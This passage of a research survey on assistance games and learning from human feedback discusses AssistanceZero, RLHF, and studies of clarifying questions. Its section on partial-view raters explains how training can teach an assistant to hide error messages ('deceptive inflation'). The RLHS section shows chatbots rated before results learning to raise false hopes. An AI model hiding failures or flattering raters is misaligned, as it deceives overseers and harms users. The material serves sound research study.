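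Much of this failure comes from the reward. An assistant that places a block correctly with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so building increases its expected reward only if $p$ is above 1/2. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so it first learns to stop building. The reward is also noisy because it includes the human's successes and mistakes, which the assistant barely controls. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for correct blocks, helped slightly. But the researchers warn that an assistant with its own reward could gain by keeping the human from building, so that it can place the blocks itself.

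### Predicting the goal and searching ahead

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. This search requires the next state and reward for each move, but in the building game the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a blueprint the assistant can't see.

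The network makes four estimates from the history of play: which of the assistant's actions are promising, how much reward is still to come, what the human will do next, and which type of block belongs at each location. To choose an action, the program simulates many continuations. In each one, it picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, works out the new state, and credits the step with its average reward over the predicted goals. It then continues from the longer history. The simulated human action may change the network's prediction of the goal, so the search can account for what the assistant might learn later.

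No computer could apply Bayes' rule to $10^{400}$ houses one by one, but placing or breaking a block changes only one location, so its expected reward depends only on the probabilities for that location. With 1,100 locations and ten block types, the network has to output 11,000 probabilities. If it gives stone a probability of 80% at some empty location, placing stone there has an expected reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Suppose the assistant has built a wall one row too high, and the human breaks a block in the top row. If this raises each remaining block's probability of being wrong to 90%, breaking any one of them has an expected reward of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The trained assistant did learn from corrections in this way.

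The training program has access to each blueprint, so it can correct the goal predictions directly, whereas PPO has to learn the goal from the noisy reward. The comparison between the methods used houses not seen in training and the same imitation-based human model throughout.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
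| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, and the network alone still built 27.3% of the house. In a separate test, however, a version without memory contributed nothing. This is expected, because the evidence about the goal is in the history of play.

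### A model of how people build

An assistant trained with an unrealistic model of a human may be useless to a real person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 games, half played alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant, and compared several models of human play. In the table, cross-entropy measures how poorly each model predicted the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

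| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained by PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, trained by AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational human, predicted people badly and built far too fast. The imitation model predicted them well but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. The combined model uses a method called piKL, which searches over human-like actions from the imitation model and favours those that earn reward. The researchers also trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best overall. The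 Boltzmann formula that most of the theory relies on seems a poor choice for a task this long.

### Sixteen players and three assistants

The researchers mainly compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained the way developers begin training chatbots. They first trained a network, which could not see the blueprint, to predict the next action in 10,000 simulated games. They then fine-tuned it to imitate the experienced player who had acted as an assistant in the recordings, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The combined human model needed 245 actions alone, 241 with this assistant, and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant.

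Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in varying order and without knowing which assistant they had. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

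This is the best evidence so far that solving an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a large task. The comparison is less informative about why it worked. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games with an expert to imitate, while AssistanceZero trained in simulation against a reward computed from the true blueprint. The study included no assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because raters would find it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left. It also included no assistant that first inferred the blueprint and then built from it, so it doesn't compare the game with IRL. AssistanceZero itself contains a form of IRL, since its goal prediction is a learned substitute for the posterior over $\theta$.

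The assistant is also a best response to a human model that was fixed before the assistant's training began. *AssistanceZero* defines the human's policy as depending only on the state and $\theta$, and cites the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal policy has this form. But in the 2016 result, her policy can also depend on the assistant's belief, which is how she knows when to stop teaching. The fitted model does have a memory, so it can reproduce any reactions to an assistant that occur in the recordings, but it can't find a better way for people to behave.

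The researchers had good reason not to train both players together. The simulated human might have learned a private code, such as pressing red to mean blue, and the assistant would then have misread real people. Their success therefore supports learning and acting within one policy and using realistic human models, but a designer who thinks only in terms of a single-agent POMDP could have built the same assistant.

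### Human feedback as reward learning

Language models are a more important test, because developers already train them on human judgements. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual procedure. A reward model learns from thousands of ranked comparisons, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more probable while limiting how far the language model can change. The standard theory treats each comparison as a Boltzmann-rational choice between two outputs. This is reward learning with a passive rater, who can only state preferences and doesn't take part in the conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that even these raters can act strategically, as players in a game, but standard training ignores this.

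Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a conversation with a language model could be set up as an assistance game. The human's and the assistant's messages are their actions, and the conversation so far is the state. The reward parameter $\theta$ is a written description of a task that only the human sees. A second language model is prompted to act as a human with that task, and a third judges at the end whether the assistant has completed it. For a programming assistant, $\theta$ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

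The assistant would start without knowing the task and be scored on the whole conversation, so training would reward asking a question that led to a better result. The researchers also expect less deception, because an assistant that merely fooled the simulated human would still get a low score from a judge who knows the task.

### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the worry about deception by analysing a rater who sees only part of what an assistant did and has to guess the rest. She compares outputs by the value she expects given what she saw. If the learning algorithm assumes that she saw everything, it ends up maximising how good the work looks to her.

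In their leading example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. Some invented values show what happens. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and a success is worth 6. A visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −6, because nobody knows to fix it. An honest attempt is then worth $(6-4)/2 = 1$ on average, while an attempt with hidden errors is worth 0. But after a hidden failure, the rater sees an empty log. If she thinks with probability $p$ that it conceals a failure and otherwise that the assistant didn't try, which is worth 0, she values it at $-6p$. Hiding errors then appears to be worth

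$$\frac{6 - 6p}{2} = 3 - 3p,$$

which is more than 1 whenever $p$ is below 2/3. Training teaches the assistant to hide errors unless the rater is very suspicious.

Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, which they call "overjustification". Suppose a success with an empty log is worth 6 and a success with a long, tedious log is worth 5. A rater who thinks an empty log has only a 50% chance of meaning success values it at 3, so the assistant learns to produce long logs. Lang and colleagues prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that is rated best but isn't truly optimal must have at least one of these two faults, compared with a truly optimal policy that is rated lower.

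One remedy is to give the learning algorithm a correct model of what the rater sees and believes. In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors. The rater's comparisons can therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases.

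The correction is a better model of a fixed human, which a single-agent learner can also use. The proposed language-model game doesn't automatically avoid the problem. If the assistant works outside the conversation, a judge that reads only the conversation is another rater with a partial view. Tests that run the finished code are harder to game, at least on the points they cover.

### Ratings before and after the result

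Raters can also be wrong because they judge advice before they know how it turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots in two ways, both using a large language model in place of human raters. The model rated one chatbot immediately after the conversation and the other after seeing a simulated result of the purchase. The simulation can be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

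They then tested the chatbots with 200 people shopping for items with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1 (depending on its price), an unsuitable one was worth −1, and buying nothing was worth 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
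| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Users were initially almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots, but those who used the first would on average have done better to buy nothing. Liang and colleagues corrected this by changing only what the rater knows when she gives her rating. They did not make her a player, so a designer can remove this incentive to deceive without using an assistance game.

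### Training over whole conversations

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows that rating one response at a time also discourages questions. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying how to treat punctuation or common words. One response guesses and supplies code that turns out to be wrong, while another asks the user for these details. A judge of helpfulness prefers the code because it looks more complete. Both responses score zero on task success, since one is wrong and the other contains no solution. The question scores slightly higher on a measure that also counts efficiency and engagement, but it scores much higher only when the training program simulates the next few turns.

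Their method therefore scores a response by the average quality of the conversations that follow it. A language model with a hidden goal $g$ plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. Each conversation's quality is the sum of task success, a length penalty and a rating of how engaging the conversation is. Except for the last two terms, this is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal. An assistance game would not reward engagement for its own sake, because a question in such a game matters only if the answer improves the result.

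Wu and colleagues report that their trained models did 18.5% better on the tasks than the same model prompted to ask questions. That figure is relative, and the absolute gains are modest. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. "Interactivity" rose by 46%, but the training had rewarded a similar quality.

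The study with people is more convincing. Wu and colleagues had 201 participants write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. Users of the trained model also finished 10.4% sooner. Participants took longest with the model that had only a prompt, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions.

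### Learning which questions to ask

Asking well means asking about what matters most. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question $a$ after a conversation $h$ as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h],$$

where $o$ is the answer, $y$ is what the assistant produces and $U$ is its value to the user. Like the gain from waiting in the off-switch game, this is the best expected result with the reply minus the best without it.

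The assistant's training data came from detailed descriptions of photographs, each with up to 15 details removed and the rest rewritten as an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user with access to the full description answered the assistant's questions. The reward was the share of the removed details that appeared in the assistant's final description. For each request, the program ran 32 conversations and reinforced those that recovered more details than the average. If four details are missing and the average conversation recovers two, one that recovers three gets a score of $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$.

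When each model could ask one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the gain came from asking rather than from better guesses. In the comparisons with a fixed number of questions, the trained model's questions averaged 22 to 37 words longer. Pranav M R and colleagues also ran 456 sessions with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a picture and could stop answering at any time. Participants matched the pictures significantly better with the trained assistant, with fewer questions and in less time.

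*SpeakRL* (2025) reports a similar result for task-oriented conversations. Its trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the untrained model's and about 5% higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.0, a commercial model. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering correctly after the clarification as the remaining bottleneck.

These studies support an assistance model in practice. The assistant is uncertain about a hidden goal, it learns while it works, and people benefit. But each simulated user follows a policy that the designer chose. Pranav M R and colleagues instruct their simulated users never to volunteer details, so these users cannot teach the assistant.

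### How lifelike the simulated user is

The outcome then depends on the simulated user, as it did on the human model in Minecraft. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studies training agents with less-than-ideal users. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a second assistant with users who might stop answering at any point. With impatient users, it should in theory have done at least as well as the first, but it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the assistant trained with patient users. The difference is small, but it suggests that a more accurate human model doesn't help much if training can't make use of it.

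Other researchers train the simulator itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward it for replies that a judge can't distinguish from a real user's. *MIMESIS* (2026) points out that chat records show what people wrote but generally not why, and adds data in which users report their reasons for sending each message. This addresses the gap that Milli and Dragan found between predicting people's behaviour and inferring their goals. A simulator can sound exactly like a person and still connect words to the wrong goals, and an assistant trained with it would learn those connections.

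### What a trained network has learned

Rohin Shah favoured assistance over reward learning when he compared them, but he doubts that assistance will work as a solution if advanced AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. Training searches for a program that scores well, and that program then does the reasoning. The safety argument holds only if the program is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. But many programs behave identically in training, as with the delivery robot that learned to head for the lift, and some of them don't reason this way.

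In the pie example, suppose that in every training case the filling is unknown and the woman soon returns. A program that waits because it is uncertain and a program that always waits until someone speaks would both earn the full reward. If she then leaves a note saying "cherry", the first program starts baking while the second keeps waiting. A third program might wait in kitchens and follow its own guess everywhere else. Shah adds that attempts to rule out the wrong programs lead back to problems that other alignment researchers already work on.

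Stuart Russell answered a similar doubt by suggesting that future systems might combine training with explicit search, as AlphaZero does. AssistanceZero is such a system, and an engineer can see which block it predicts at each location. This helps, but the goal prediction also comes from training, so it may fail on unfamiliar houses. The assistant performed just as well without the search, so a designer who wants a faster system has good reason to remove the search and use the network alone. The proposal for language models has no separate goal prediction to inspect, so Shah's objection applies to it in full. The objection also applies to a language model trained by RLHF, so it is not a reason to return to reward learning.

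Studies of clarifying questions show the gap between training and reasoning on a small scale. Wu and colleagues tested their model on ambiguous and unambiguous questions unlike its training tasks. After training, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10%. It had mostly learned to ask more often, and had become only slightly better at asking when clarification was needed. If both kinds of question were equally common, about 66% of its requests for clarification would be justified, compared with 63% before training.

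Pranav M R and colleagues trained their assistants to ask a set number of questions, but not to decide when to stop. They then let the assistants make that decision. The assistants could now ask up to twice as many questions as there were missing details, and asking more would not have reduced their reward. With patient users, both trained assistants nevertheless asked fewer questions than before. Across all the tests where they could choose when to stop, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing information.
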